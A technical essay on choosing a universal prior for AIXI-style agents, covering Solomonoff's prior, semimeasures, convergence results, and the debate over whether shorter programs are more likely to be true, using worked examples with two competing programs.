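# Choosing a universal prior for AIXI-style agents: simplicity, speed and truth

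## Universal priors and the agents built on them

A universal prior is a set of starting probabilities for a learner that knows nothing yet about the source of its observations. It gives some probability to every computer program that could be producing those observations, so no computable pattern starts out with probability zero. The standard version gives a program of $n$ bits a weight of $2^{-n}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964, and Leonid Levin gave it a rigorous form around 1970. In 2000, Marcus Hutter combined it with decision theory to define AIXI, an idealised agent that predicts with a universal prior and picks the actions it expects to bring the most reward.

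No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate the prior exactly. People study it as a precise definition of what an agent would do with unlimited computing power and no prior knowledge. The definition is only as good as the weights it gives to programs, because two programs can match every observation so far and predict different next ones, and then only the weights determine how much each prediction counts. Researchers disagree about what the weights mean. Some hold that short programs really are more likely to be true, others that $2^{-n}$ is one convention among many, and others that a program's running time should also count against it (a *speed prior*).

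### Sequences, machines and programs

The basic task is to predict a sequence of bits, one at a time. After each bit, the learner gives a probability that the next one will be a 1. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that inductive problems in general, including classification and curve-fitting, can be put in this form by writing the data so far as a string of bits and predicting how the string continues.

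Hypotheses about the sequence are programs that run on a *reference machine*. This is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can imitate any other computer once it has read a description of it. A *monotone* machine suits prediction because its output, like a record of observations, may go on forever but is never revised. It reads its input tape and writes its output in one direction only, so it cannot take back a bit.

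The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program $p$ that makes the reference machine $U$ print it:

$$K(x)=\min_{p}\{\ell(p) : U(p)=x\}$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a thousand 9s in a row with a thousand random digits. A very short program prints the 9s, but for the random digits there is generally no shorter program than one that contains the digits themselves. Changing the reference machine changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant that does not depend on the string, because a program for one machine also works on another if an interpreter precedes it. This is the *invariance theorem*. The constant is the length of the interpreter, and the theorem does not guarantee that it is small.

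### The prior as a coin-tossing experiment

Suppose that someone fills the input tape of the reference machine by tossing a fair coin for each bit, and then lets the machine run. Most tapes produce nothing of interest. A few make the machine print a string that begins with the data $x$. The *Solomonoff prior* $M(x)$ is the probability of that happening:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

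The notation $x*$ means "$x$, possibly followed by more". The sum runs over *minimal* programs. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, call a program $p$ minimal if the machine has read exactly $p$ when it writes the last bit of $x$. The coin flips produce $p$ with probability $2^{-\ell(p)}$, because all $\ell(p)$ flips must match the bits of $p$.

The universal prior's preference for short programs follows from treating all input tapes as equally likely. Among tapes of 20 bits, a 10-bit program leaves 10 bits free, so it appears at the start of $2^{10}=1{,}024$ tapes, while a 14-bit program leaves 6 bits free and appears at the start of only 64. The shorter program therefore gets 16 times the weight. Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as a fundamental justification for Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer simple explanations, because the argument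 derives a preference for simplicity from indifference between tapes. However, these are the tapes of one particular machine, and a large part of the dispute about universal priors is whether treating them as equally likely is a neutral starting point.

The weights make sense only if programs are *self-delimiting*, meaning that the machine can tell from the program itself where it ends. There are $2^n$ bit strings of length $n$. If each counted as a separate program with weight $2^{-n}$, the programs of each length would have a total weight of 1, and the total over all lengths would be infinite. Self-delimiting programs avoid this because none of them is the beginning of another. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, illustrate such a code with three objects: 0 stands for a carrot, 10 for an apple and 11 for an orange. Because 0 is already a codeword,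 no longer codeword can start with 0. The weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which sum to 1. In general, a fraction $2^{-\ell}$ of all infinite coin-toss sequences start with a given codeword of length $\ell$. No sequence starts with two different codewords, so these fractions sum to at most 1, a result known as *Kraft's inequality*. The minimal programs for a given $x$ automatically satisfy the condition that none is the beginning of another, because if the machine has already printed $x$ after reading $p$, any longer program that starts with $p$ is not minimal.

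### The prior as a mixture

The second way to build a universal prior is to list hypotheses that are themselves probabilistic (a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, say) and to average their predictions. The hypotheses in the list are not quite ordinary probability distributions. They are *semimeasures*, which may leak. An ordinary distribution splits the probability of a string $x$ completely between its two continuations $x0$ and $x1$. A semimeasure $\nu$ need only satisfy

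$$\nu(x)\ \geq\ \nu(x0)+\nu(x1), \qquad \nu(\text{empty string})\leq 1.$$

The leak in probability comes from programs that stop producing output. For example, suppose a machine reads one random bit. If the bit is 0, it prints 1s forever. If the bit is 1, it prints a single 1 and keeps running without printing anything more. Its output begins with 1 with probability 1, with 11 with probability 1/2, and with 10 with probability 0, so half of the probability is lost after the first symbol.

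Excluding such machines would be neater, but *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that no procedure can determine which programs have the defect. The paper distinguishes two interpretations of the missing probability, as a real chance that the sequence ends or as a flaw in the predictor. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) takes a deflationary view, treating semimeasures mainly as a formal device for reaching a class of hypotheses that contains its own universal mixtures.

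Every semimeasure on the list must also be *lower semicomputable*, which means that some program can approximate its values from below, without giving a bound on the error. $M$ is lower semicomputable because one can run all programs in parallel, a little longer each round, and add $2^{-\ell(p)}$ to a running total each time another minimal program $p$ prints $x$. The total never decreases, but one cannot tell whether more programs will add to it.

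The universal mixture is then

$$\xi_U(x)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x),$$

where the sum covers all lower semicomputable semimeasures and $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that describes $\nu$. Each hypothesis starts with a weight that halves for every bit of its description.

$M$ appears to contain only deterministic programs while $\xi_U$ contains random processes too, so it may seem odd that they should agree. Troiani and Murfet show where the random processes are hiding in $M$. Some input tapes begin with the code for a machine $T$, and the coin tosses that follow serve as random bits for $T$ to draw on. If the code for $T$ has length $\ell_T$, then tapes of this kind guarantee

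$$M(x)\ \geq\ 2^{-\ell_T}\,P_T(x)\quad\text{for every }x,$$

where $P_T(x)$ is the probability that $T$ prints $x$ from random input. This property is called *dominance*, and it is what makes a prior universal: whatever any hypothesis in the class predicts, the prior gives it at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that the hypothesis does.

$M$ and $\xi_U$ dominate each other, so each is at least a constant fraction of the other on every string. If the constant is $2^{-20}$, the two priors may still differ widely in their predictions of a particular bit, but their total prediction losses, on the logarithmic scale defined below, never differ by more than 20 bits, however long the sequence. Sterkenburg's representation theorem shows that the set of priors obtainable by feeding coin flips to some universal machine is the same as the set obtainable by mixing with some computable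 choice of weights.

$M(x)$ is also sometimes loosely equated with $2^{-K(x)}$, which makes a string's probability depend only on its shortest program. For finite objects, where the program must print exactly $x$ and halt, this holds up to a constant factor by the coding theorem, which the *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) set out. For the beginnings of endless sequences, Sterkenburg points out that the corresponding match fails even up to a constant factor, so the sum over all programs can exceed its largest term by more than any fixed factor.

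### Updating, and two programs that disagree

Learning under a universal prior is ordinary Bayesian updating. After each new bit, the learner multiplies the weight of every hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that bit, then rescales so that the weights sum to 1. For a deterministic program the probability is either 1 or 0. A program that printed the wrong bit drops out for good. The programs that printed the right bit keep their weights in exactly the same proportion to each other as before. The prediction for the next bit $b$ after data $x$ is

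$$M(b\mid x)=\frac{M(xb)}{M(x)},$$

the weight of the surviving programs that print $b$ next, as a fraction of the weight of all the survivors.

Suppose two surviving programs, A and B, both print all the data observed so far and then continue without reading any more input.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 bits | 14 bits |
| Steps to print the data | 4,096 | 16 |
| Next bit | 1 | 0 |
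| Weight under $2^{-\text{length}}$ | 1/1,024 | 1/16,384 |

The prior favours A by 16 to 1. If A and B were the only programs left, the learner would assign a probability of 16/17, or about 94%, to the next bit being 1. The observations so far have not changed the ratio, and even a billion would not change it if A and B agreed on all of them. The next bit will rule out one of the programs, because they predict different values.

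The weight $2^{-\text{length}}$ doesn't depend on running time, so A isn't penalized for needing 256 times as many steps as B. The full prior $M$ adds up the weights of all programs that predict the same bit, rather than comparing two individual programs. If 16 different 14-bit programs all fitted the data and continued with a 0, together they would weigh as much as A, and the learner would be evenly split.

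### AIXI

An agent acts as well as predicts, so its observations depend partly on what it does. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes the interaction between an agent and its environment as a series of cycles. In each cycle the agent outputs an action, and the environment returns a percept consisting of an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's goal is to maximize its total reward over a lifetime of $m$ cycles.

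Hutter begins with the case where the agent knows the true probability $\mu(q)$ of each possible environment $q$. The problem is then a matter of calculation: for each policy (a rule that maps histories to actions), work out the total reward it would collect in each environment, average these totals with the probabilities $\mu(q)$, and adopt the policy with the highest average. AIXI is what results when the agent does not know $\mu$ and uses a universal prior instead. At cycle $k$ its policy is

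$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{q\ \text{fits the history}}2^{-\ell(q)}\;V_{k:m}(\pi,q).$$

The agent considers every environment program $q$ that would have returned exactly the percepts received so far in response to the actions taken so far. For each policy $\pi$, it computes $V_{k:m}(\pi,q)$, the reward that $\pi$ would collect from $q$ between now and the end of the agent's life. It weights each result by $2^{-\ell(q)}$, adds them up over all such programs, and acts on the policy with the largest sum.

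The prior enters the formula only through the factor $2^{-\ell(q)}$. The rest of the formula handles planning, so switching to a different prior requires changing only that factor. The programs $q$ take the agent's actions as input, so the prior assigns probabilities to percepts *given* actions, but not to the actions themselves. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this action-conditioned version a chronological semimeasure.

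Suppose that A and B are now environment programs, the only two that fit AIXI's history, and that AIXI must choose between two levers. The left lever gives 1 unit of reward if A is the true environment and nothing if B is. The right lever gives nothing under A and $r$ units under B. Because A is four bits shorter than B, AIXI gives A 16 times the weight of B, so it pulls the left lever if $r$ is below 16 and the right lever if $r$ is above 16. The probability missing from a semimeasure also matters here in a way that it did not for prediction. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* notes that if this missing probability represents the agent's death, one has to decide what value to assign to a history that stops.

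### Three things that the weight could mean

Everyone in this debate can write down the number 1/1,024 for program A. They may mean quite different things by it.

It could be a degree of belief: before any data, the learner thinks A is 16 times as likely as B to be the true source, and would bet accordingly. Sunehag and Hutter derive this reading from requirements on how an agent behaves. Their agent must guess with programs, must accept and reject bets consistently, must let its initial choice between programs depend only on their length and on the stakes, and must not change its mind about a program that new data leave intact. Consistent betting makes the agent act as though it had probabilities, the requirement about length fixes what they are, and the last requirement yields Bayesian updating. The requirement about length matters most here because it makes the probabilities depend on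 the encoding. In their fruit-and-vegetable example, the carrot gets a probability of 1/2 when the three objects are coded as 0, 10 and 11, with the carrot as 0, but 1/3 when each object has its own letter in a three-letter alphabet. The derivation determines which beliefs go with a given encoding of the possibilities, but it gives no reason to expect carrots half the time.

The weight could also be a chance, the frequency with which a random process produces A. In the coin-tossing experiment this is true by construction, since one tape in 1,024 begins with A. Applied to the world, it is a factual conjecture about where data come from. Sterkenburg suggests that perhaps the most natural way to understand the assumption behind the Solomonoff prior is that some monotone machine with random input generates the data. If something like this were true, and the reference machine were the right one,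 the degrees of belief above would be correct for the same reason that a probability of 1/6 per face is correct for a fair die. Without the conjecture, 1/1,024 describes only the hypothetical coin-tossing experiment.

The third possibility is that the weight is an entry in an account and says nothing about what is likely. Prediction theory scores a predictor by its *log loss*: if it gave probability $p$ to the bit that occurred, it loses $-\log_2 p$ bits. Losses add up over time, so a predictor's total loss on a sequence $x$ is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the whole of $x$. The mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is $w_i\,\mu_i(x)$, the weight of hypothesis $i$ times the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data. So $\xi(x)\geq w_i\,\mu_i(x)$. Taking logarithms gives

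$$\text{loss of the mixture}-\text{loss of hypothesis }i\ \leq\ -\log_2 w_i.$$

The left-hand side is the *regret*. A mixture that gives A and B the weights in the table loses at most 10 bits more than A and at most 14 bits more than B, on any sequence of any length. Sterkenburg stresses that the bound holds on *each* sequence. It does not require any hypothesis in the mixture to be true. The lower a hypothesis's weight, the more the mixture can lose relative to it, so one could set the weights by asking which hypotheses one would most regret having neglected.

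Program length also affects search time. Hutter's computable variant of AIXI, which considers only programs of up to $l$ bits and allows $t$ steps per cycle, takes time on the order of $t\cdot 2^{l}$ because it has to go through roughly $2^{l}$ programs. A 14-bit program takes longer to reach than a 10-bit one because more candidates come before it. One can accept this as a reason to try the shorter program first without having a view on whether it is more likely to be true.

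Much of the argument for universal priors consists of theorems that treat the prior's weights as accounting entries. These priors appeal to people largely because the weights can also be read as degrees of belief, but moving from one reading to the other requires a further premise.

### Truth-tracking and convergence

The best-known results about the Solomonoff prior are convergence theorems. In the deterministic case the argument is short. If a program of $n$ bits generates the sequence, then $M$ gives every stretch of the sequence a probability of at least $2^{-n}$, so its total log loss is at most $n$ bits. The probability that $M$ withholds from the correct bit at each step is never more than the loss at that step in natural logarithms. It follows that

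$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\bigl(1-M(x_t\mid x_{<t})\bigr)\ \leq\ n\ln 2,$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the data before step $t$. An infinite sum of non-negative terms can be finite only if the terms shrink to zero, so the predictions must approach certainty in the right bits. If A is the true source, the errors sum to at most 6.9 over the whole of time, and if B is, to at most 9.7. Rathmanner and Hutter also report Solomonoff's 1978 extension to random sources. When a computable distribution $\mu$ generates the data, the expected squared differences between $M$'s predictions and the true probabilities have a finite sum, bounded by $K(\mu)\ln 2$ plus a constant.

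These results are strong, but they don't establish whether short programs are more likely to be true, because the proof requires only that the true hypothesis has some positive weight. If the weights were swapped, so that B had $2^{-10}$ and A had $2^{-14}$, the theorem would still hold, with a bound of 6.9 for B and 9.7 for A. Even if B had a weight of $2^{-1000}$, the predictions would still converge if B were true, with a bound of 693.

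Convergence does not settle whether a prior is *truth-tracking*, meaning that the hypotheses it ranks higher are in fact more likely to be true, before the data have separated them. In the example, the prior tracks the truth if the 10-bit program is right more often than the 14-bit program across all the occasions when both fit the evidence but disagree about what comes next. Taking the weights at face value is a much stricter requirement, because the 10-bit program must then be right about 16 times in 17. A prior could meet the first requirement and fail the second.

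Enough data makes the prior irrelevant to the choice between any fixed pair of programs that disagree somewhere, but there is always another pair that the data has not yet separated. For example, a variant of the program currently doing best could copy it for the first million bits and then print the opposite. After a million bits, the variant fits the evidence perfectly, and the only thing counting against it is the extra length needed to specify when it switches. Even a learner that has converged for practical purposes therefore depends on the prior's ordering of programs each time it expects the next observation to resemble the earlier ones. The bound limits the total error but does not give a time by which the errors must have occurred.

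Two programs may print the same infinite sequence by different routes, one long but fast and the other short but slow. No observation could distinguish them, so their relative weight never changes from what the prior assigned. This is harmless if the goal is only prediction, because both programs predict the same things, but it matters to anyone who wants to say which is the true account of how the data arose.

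## The view that shorter programs are more likely to be true

The strongest interpretation of the universal prior's weights is that shorter programs really are more likely to be true, so that the 10-bit program A is more likely than the 14-bit program B to be the source of the data. The case for this view rests on some combination of three premises: that something like a random draw of programs produced the world, that a learner who knows nothing should treat equally long strings of code as equally likely, and that there are too many long programs for each of them to be probable. Much of the premises' appeal is that none of them is about simplicity, whereas an older version of the view assumed outright that simpler hypotheses are more likely.

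### Jeffreys's simplicity postulate

Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, wanted to give every possible scientific law a starting probability. He could not make them all equally probable, because there are infinitely many. His *simplicity postulate* gives simpler laws higher probabilities, and he measured simplicity mainly by counting a law's adjustable parameters. Fleig-Goldstein illustrates the postulate with curves in seminar notes on Elliott Sober's book *Ockham's Razors*. The simplest curve gets 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on up through the polynomials, so the probabilities add up to 1.

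Karl Popper objected that this breaks the rules of probability. Every straight line is a parabola whose squared term has a coefficient of zero, so "the law is a line" cannot be more probable than "the law is a parabola". The usual fix is to count something as a parabola only if that coefficient differs from zero. The two hypotheses then exclude each other, but the postulate now implies that the single value zero is more probable than all the other values together. Sober finds this implausible, but Fleig-Goldstein thinks Sober's reaction begs the question, since this is what Jeffreys was asserting.

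Programs suit the postulate better than curves do, because neither of the programs A and B is a special case of the other. One can also list all programs in order, whereas Fleig-Goldstein doubts that anyone could list all scientific hypotheses. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, based prior probabilities on program length in one of four models of induction. He claimed few rigorous results and examined the models' accuracy informally.

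Changing the measure of simplicity does not explain why simpler hypotheses should get higher prior probabilities. According to Fleig-Goldstein, Jeffreys's only argument was that we all believe we can learn from experience, and that we could not do so unless simpler laws started with higher probabilities. Learning a law requires giving it some positive probability at the start, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. But simpler laws need not start with higher probabilities, since a scientist who gave 1/2 to cubics and 1/8 to straight lines could also learn from experience.

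Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, calls this kind of explanation circular. Someone gives simple theories high prior probabilities, applies Bayes's theorem, and finds that the result favors simple theories. Kelly objects that the same procedure would "explain" any other bias equally well, though he does not demand that knowledge rest on a secure foundation. He also compares a fixed preference for simplicity to a broken thermometer, whose reading carries no information about the temperature because it never changes with it.

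Comparing the prior to a stuck thermometer is a little unfair, since nobody expects a prior to respond to the facts. The agent does that by updating the prior on data. A stuck thermometer is still accurate if the room happens to be at the temperature it shows. Similarly, a defender of the simplicity postulate needs only some independent reason to think that shorter programs are more likely to be true in our world.

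### Worlds drawn at random

A random process that actually produces A more often than B would be such a reason. Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, imagines a "Great Programmer" who runs every computable universe, including ours, on one computer. The first program gets every second step, the next gets every second step of those that remain, and so on, so that each program eventually gets as many steps as it needs. Infinitely many programs reproduce our history so far, and most of them are very long, so Schmidhuber asks how likely it is that a short one is running us. To answer this, he fills the input tape with random symbols, as in the coin-tossing experiment. By the coding theorem, the shortest programs for a finite history account for at least a fixed fraction of its probability, and he concludes that our program is probably short.

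The best argument for this picture is that the world is orderly. There are $2^n$ possible records of $n$ bits, but fewer than $2^{n-c}$ programs shorter than $n-c$ bits, so fewer than one record in $2^c$ has a program more than $c$ bits shorter than the record itself. If our history were drawn at random from all possible histories, the chance of being able to compress a million-bit record of it by more than 100 bits would be below $2^{-100}$. If a *program* were drawn at random instead, orderly records would be common. Lang, in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, bases his whole account on the assumption that our universe has a random description instead of a random history, and shows without using Kolmogorov complexity that hypotheses with short codes are then more likely.

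The orderliness of the world is strong evidence against random histories, but much weaker evidence for fair coin tosses on a particular machine, because many other ways of drawing programs would also produce orderly worlds. Suppose the coin lands 0 nine times in ten. If the shorter program, A, contains five 1s and five 0s, the coin produces it with probability $0.1^5\times 0.9^5$, or about 6 in a million. If the longer program, B, contains two 1s and twelve 0s, its probability is $0.1^2\times 0.9^{12}$, or about 2,800 in a million, which makes it about 480 times as likely as A. The resulting prior is still universal, and a fair coin feeding some other universal machine would give the same one. So the argument depends on knowing which coin and which machine were used, and nobody has a way to find that out.

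Schmidhuber, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, gets by with a weaker premise. He assumes only that the probability distribution $P$ from which our universe comes has a finite description. The reasoning is easiest to follow when $P$ is computable and a program of $d$ bits describes it. A standard coding method then gives each history $x$ a codeword of roughly $-\log_2 P(x)$ bits, with shorter codewords for more probable histories. The description of $P$, followed by the codeword, is enough to reconstruct $x$. Allowing a constant $c$ for the decoding instructions,

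$$K(x)\ \leq\ d+c-\log_2 P(x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad P(x)\ \leq\ 2^{\,d+c}\cdot 2^{-K(x)}.$$

If $d+c$ is 100 bits, a history whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long has a probability of at most $2^{-900}$. Schmidhuber proves related results for a far wider class of distributions, including some whose values a program can approximate, but with no computable bound on the error.

I think this is the most persuasive version of the random-generation argument because it does not depend on fair coins.

 

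But the inequality gives an upper bound on the probability of complex histories and no lower bound on the probability of simple ones. It also has a slack of $d+c$ bits, so when the complexities of two histories differ by less than that, either can be more probable under $P$. The four-bit gap between A and B is far too small for the result to show which is more probable.

Very complex worlds are individually improbable but keep some probability as a group. Schmidhuber therefore calls Occam's razor only "partially justified" for one of the priors he studies, under which the most complex histories are so numerous that their total probability never shrinks to zero. Something similar happens when coin tosses supply the input, because a short program can copy the remaining random bits to the output. If that program takes 20 bits, the probability that the world is pure noise is at least about one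 in a million.

Schmidhuber finds a random source unsatisfying in a theory of everything, because a random string has no compact explanation. He instead runs all the programs and adds up the weights of those that print a given history, so that nothing random happens. But the computer then runs A and B once each, so the ratio of 16 to 1 has to come from a further rule about how likely an observer is to be in each universe. That rule could equally use each program's share of the computer's steps. If binary programs are listed in order of length, the 10-bit A is within the first 2,047 places and the 14-bit B is at place 16,384 or later. Each place halves the share, so A would be more than $2^{14{,}000}$ times as likely as B. Shorter programs would still be more likely, but their weights would not follow $2^{-\text{length}}$.

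The view's implications also depend on what the programs describe. Schmidhuber points out that the program that runs every universe is very short, much shorter than almost any program that runs just one. By itself it predicts nothing, because its output contains every possible observation. Lang says the relevant hypothesis must generate one observer's data, so it must describe both a universe and the observer's place in it. Even if a universe has short laws, specifying the observer's place in it may take a long description. "Short programs are more likely" is therefore a claim about programs that generate observations, and it does not directly imply that simple physical laws are more likely.

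Finally, a random draw favours hypotheses with a short code, but it also favours those with an enormous number of long codes. Lang suggests that the free choice of a coordinate system in physics might give a hypothesis this many codes. He finds that the weights a random draw gives to hypotheses can differ from the weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ in the mixture $\xi_U$ by more than any constant factor, even though both sets of weights lead to the same overall predictions up to a constant. In an example from the discussion of his post, $\nu$ is a process that picks $\nu_0$ or $\nu_1$ with equal probability and then follows it. A learner who gives 1/3 to each of the three hypotheses makes exactly the same predictions as one who gives 1/2 to $\nu_0$ and 1/2 to $\nu_1$. The difference between their weights matters to anyone who wants to know which hypothesis is *true*, but the predictions cannot settle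 it. When asked whether he believes that our world really is a random draw, Lang answers that the idea is probably just a useful model.

### Equal weight for strings of equal length

One can also argue from ignorance, without claiming anything about how the world arose. Rathmanner and Hutter assume that some program of at most $\ell$ bits governs the world. Following Epicurus, who advised keeping every explanation that fits the evidence, they give each of the $2^\ell$ strings of length $\ell$ the same probability. Padding a program of $n$ bits to length $\ell$ in every possible way gives it a total probability of $2^{-n}$, as in the count of 20-bit tapes. Equal weights are impossible over an infinite list of programs, because any positive weight would add up to infinity and a weight of zero would add up to zero. This argument avoids the problem by using a finite set, and because $\ell$ cancels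 out, the result is the same however large the set is.

The trouble with arguments from ignorance is that their answers depend on which possibilities one treats as equally likely, as Rathmanner and Hutter's own examples show. Suppose someone draws 1,000 balls, with replacement, from an urn of black and white balls. The chance that all are black is 1/1,001 if every *number* of black balls from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely, but $2^{-1000}$ if every *sequence* of colours is. Recording more detail can also change the answer. A learner who sorts ravens into black and non-black, and is indifferent between all possible proportions, expects half of them to be black. If the learner instead sorts them into black, white and coloured, and is again indifferent, the expected share of black ravens drops to a third.

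The same thing happens with A and B:

| What gets equal weight | Odds of A's prediction against B's |
|---|---|
| All 20-bit tapes | 1,024 to 64, or 16 to 1 |
| 20-bit tapes on which each unused bit must appear twice | 32 to 8, or 4 to 1 |
| Programs themselves, without padding | 1 to 1 |
| All possible continuations of the data | 1 to 1 |

The last row describes an agent that can never learn, because every continuation stays equally likely whatever the data, and that is a good reason to reject it. The first three rows all allow learning, and ignorance alone is no reason to prefer one of them to the others.

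Kelly makes the same point about an argument that seems fair to both sides. Suppose a simple theory S can be true in only one way, and a complex theory C in any of $k$ ways, $C_1$ to $C_k$. S and C each get a probability of 1/2, and C's half is divided equally among its versions. If the evidence then eliminates everything except S and $C_1$, S is $k$ times as probable as $C_1$. With $k=16$, S ends up at 16/17, the same figure as for A against B. Defenders of the argument say it would be a miracle if C were true in exactly the way that mimics S. Kelly replies that the miracle is an artefact of the prior, which gave $C_1$ only 1/32. A learner who gave all 17 possibilities equal probability would end up with S and $C_1$ at 1/2 each, so whether a prior is fair depends on how the possibilities are divided.

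Rathmanner and Hutter have a reply. They hold that the universal prior, unlike the simple rule of equal weights, is approximately unaffected by redescribing or regrouping the hypotheses. A new description, like a new reference machine, changes the complexity of a hypothesis by little more than the length of a translator. This helps when hypotheses differ in complexity by thousands of bits. It does not help A, whose lead of four bits is smaller than the length of any realistic translator. (They also assume that the reference machine is "natural", in the sense of having no built-in bias towards particular complicated strings, and they admit that nobody has a rigorous definition of this.)

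Kelly's other example concerns how the data are encoded, before any program is involved. Following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, he calls something "grue" if it is green up to a time $t$ and blue afterwards, and "bleen" if it is the reverse. One instrument reports green as 0 and blue as 1. Another reports grue as 1 and bleen as 0. If everything stays green, the first instrument prints 0s throughout, while the second switches from 1s to 0s at $t$. If specifying $t$ takes 20 extra bits, a learner attached to the first instrument assigns about a million times more probability to things staying green than to their turning blue at $t$. A learner attached to the second, with the same machine and prior, roughly reverses these odds. Kelly concludes that a bias that depends on such conventions cannot indicate anything about the world behind the instruments.

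An engineer might sensibly distrust the second instrument because it needs a clock to time the change in its reports. But that reason relies on knowledge of how instruments work, and the argument from indifference was meant for a learner without that knowledge.

### Whether the prior counts simplicity twice

The padding argument suggests that the prior may favour short programs twice, once because they have more padded copies and again through the factor $2^{-\text{length}}$. The forum post *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* gives the example of a 1,000-bit program that predicts the video feed of a whirlpool. Inserting nearly 1,000 bits of *dead code*, which the machine never executes, gives nearly $2^{1000}$ different 2,000-bit programs that all make the same prediction. A competing program that needs all of its 2,000 bits has only one version of that length. The short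 program therefore seems to have an advantage of about $2^{1000}$ before the prior penalises length.

In the coin-tossing experiment, short programs get no second reward, because $2^{-\text{length}}$ is the fraction of tapes that start with the program. Counting the tapes and then multiplying by $2^{-\text{length}}$ would favour A over B by 256 to 1. The prior $M$ favours A by 16 to 1, because its sum covers only minimal programs and omits the padded copies.

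Dead code inside a program is slightly different, since the machine does read it, and each version counts as a program of its own. But each version also pays for its own length. If it takes $g$ bits to mark where the dead code begins and ends, the versions with 1,000 bits of dead code have a combined weight of

$$2^{1000}\times 2^{-(2000+g)}\ =\ 2^{-g}\times 2^{-1000}.$$

With $g=20$, the programs with dead code add about a millionth to the weight of the original program. Summing over dead code of every length gives a larger but still finite correction. As one commenter on the post points out, the 2,000-bit program can carry dead code too, so its weight grows by the same factor. The ratio between the two weights stays at $2^{1000}$, so dead code gives the shorter program no further advantage.

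The post's author accepted that the correction was small and drew a different lesson from the exchange. A prior that gave *equal* weight to all programs below some enormous limit, such as $10^{90}$ bytes, would behave almost exactly like the Solomonoff prior, because shorter programs would have more equivalent copies below the limit. This supports the indifference argument, since nobody has to insert the preference for short programs by hand. The strength of the preference still depends on how freely the language lets one write dead code. If every unused bit had to appear twice, as in the table's second row, equal weights would favour A by only 4 to 1.

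### What counting can prove

The remaining argument doesn't depend on coin flips or on any view about which strings are equally likely. Let $P$ be any probability distribution over all programs, and let $\varepsilon$ be any positive number. At most $1/\varepsilon$ programs can have a probability of $\varepsilon$ or more, since otherwise their probabilities would add up to more than 1. Because there are only finitely many such programs, every program beyond a certain length must have a probability below $\varepsilon$.

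So anyone who spreads belief over all programs must give each sufficiently long program a very low probability, whatever their reasons for choosing $P$. Qiaochu Yuan gives a slightly stronger version in a comment on *Against Occam's Razor*, a 2018 post by zulupineapple. For any ordering of the hypotheses, the *total* probability of all those after the $N$th approaches zero as $N$ grows.

The theorem has little to do with simplicity, because it holds for programs listed in any order. The list could be sorted by length, or shuffled so that a million-bit program comes first. Along any such infinite list, the probabilities must approach zero because their sum can't exceed 1.

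It also leaves the order within any finite set completely open. Take $m$ programs, arrange them from shortest to longest, and give the $i$th program the probability

$$P(i)=0.99\times\frac{2i}{m(m+1)}.$$

These probabilities add up to 0.99. We can divide the remaining 0.01 among all other programs in proportion to $2^{-\text{length}}$. The result is a valid prior that gives every program a nonzero probability, yet every program on the list is more probable than all the shorter ones. The list could contain every program of up to a million bits. In reply to Yuan, zulupineapple observes that people could write down only finitely many hypotheses in the lifetime of the universe, so a prior on those can favor complexity as strongly as one likes. The theorem is true, but it may never apply to a choice that anyone faces.

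A sharper version of the counting argument uses averages. There are $2^n$ bit strings of length $n$, and their total probability is at most 1, so the average probability of an $n$-bit string is at most $2^{-n}$. For 10 bits the limit is 1/1,024, and for 14 bits it is 1/16,384. These limits equal the weights that the Solomonoff prior gives to A and B, but counting alone does not establish that prior, because it limits only the average probability at each length.

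In a self-delimiting code, however, not every string is a program, so the average over actual programs of a given length $n$ can be higher than $2^{-n}$. A commenter on *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* shows why this makes little difference as $n$ grows. Each of the $2^m$ strings of length $m$ has its own shortest program, which is longer than $m$ by at most a small overhead (one that grows with the logarithm of $m$ for self-delimiting programs). So at least $2^m$ different programs have length at most $m$ plus the overhead, and their average probability is at most $2^{-m}$. The average therefore declines roughly exponentially with length in any language.

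The more serious problem is that a limit on the average probability at each length doesn't ensure that shorter strings are more probable on average than longer ones. A prior can give the 10-bit strings a total probability of 1% and the 14-bit strings a total of 90%. The averages are then about 0.00001 and 0.00005, both within their limits, but the longer strings have the higher average. An individual program can also have a probability far above the limit on the average for its length. For example, a prior can give one chosen string of each length $n$ a probability of $1/(2n(n+1))$, which uses half of the total probability. The chosen 100-bit string then has a probability of about 1 in 20,000, compared with $2^{-100}$ under the standard prior.

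The ratio of 16 to 1 follows from the limits only if we also assume that the 10-bit strings as a group should get the same total probability as the 14-bit strings. Each 10-bit string then gets 16 times as much as each 14-bit string, because there are 16 times as many 14-bit strings. Kelly objected to the same step in the argument about S and C, and counting does not justify it.

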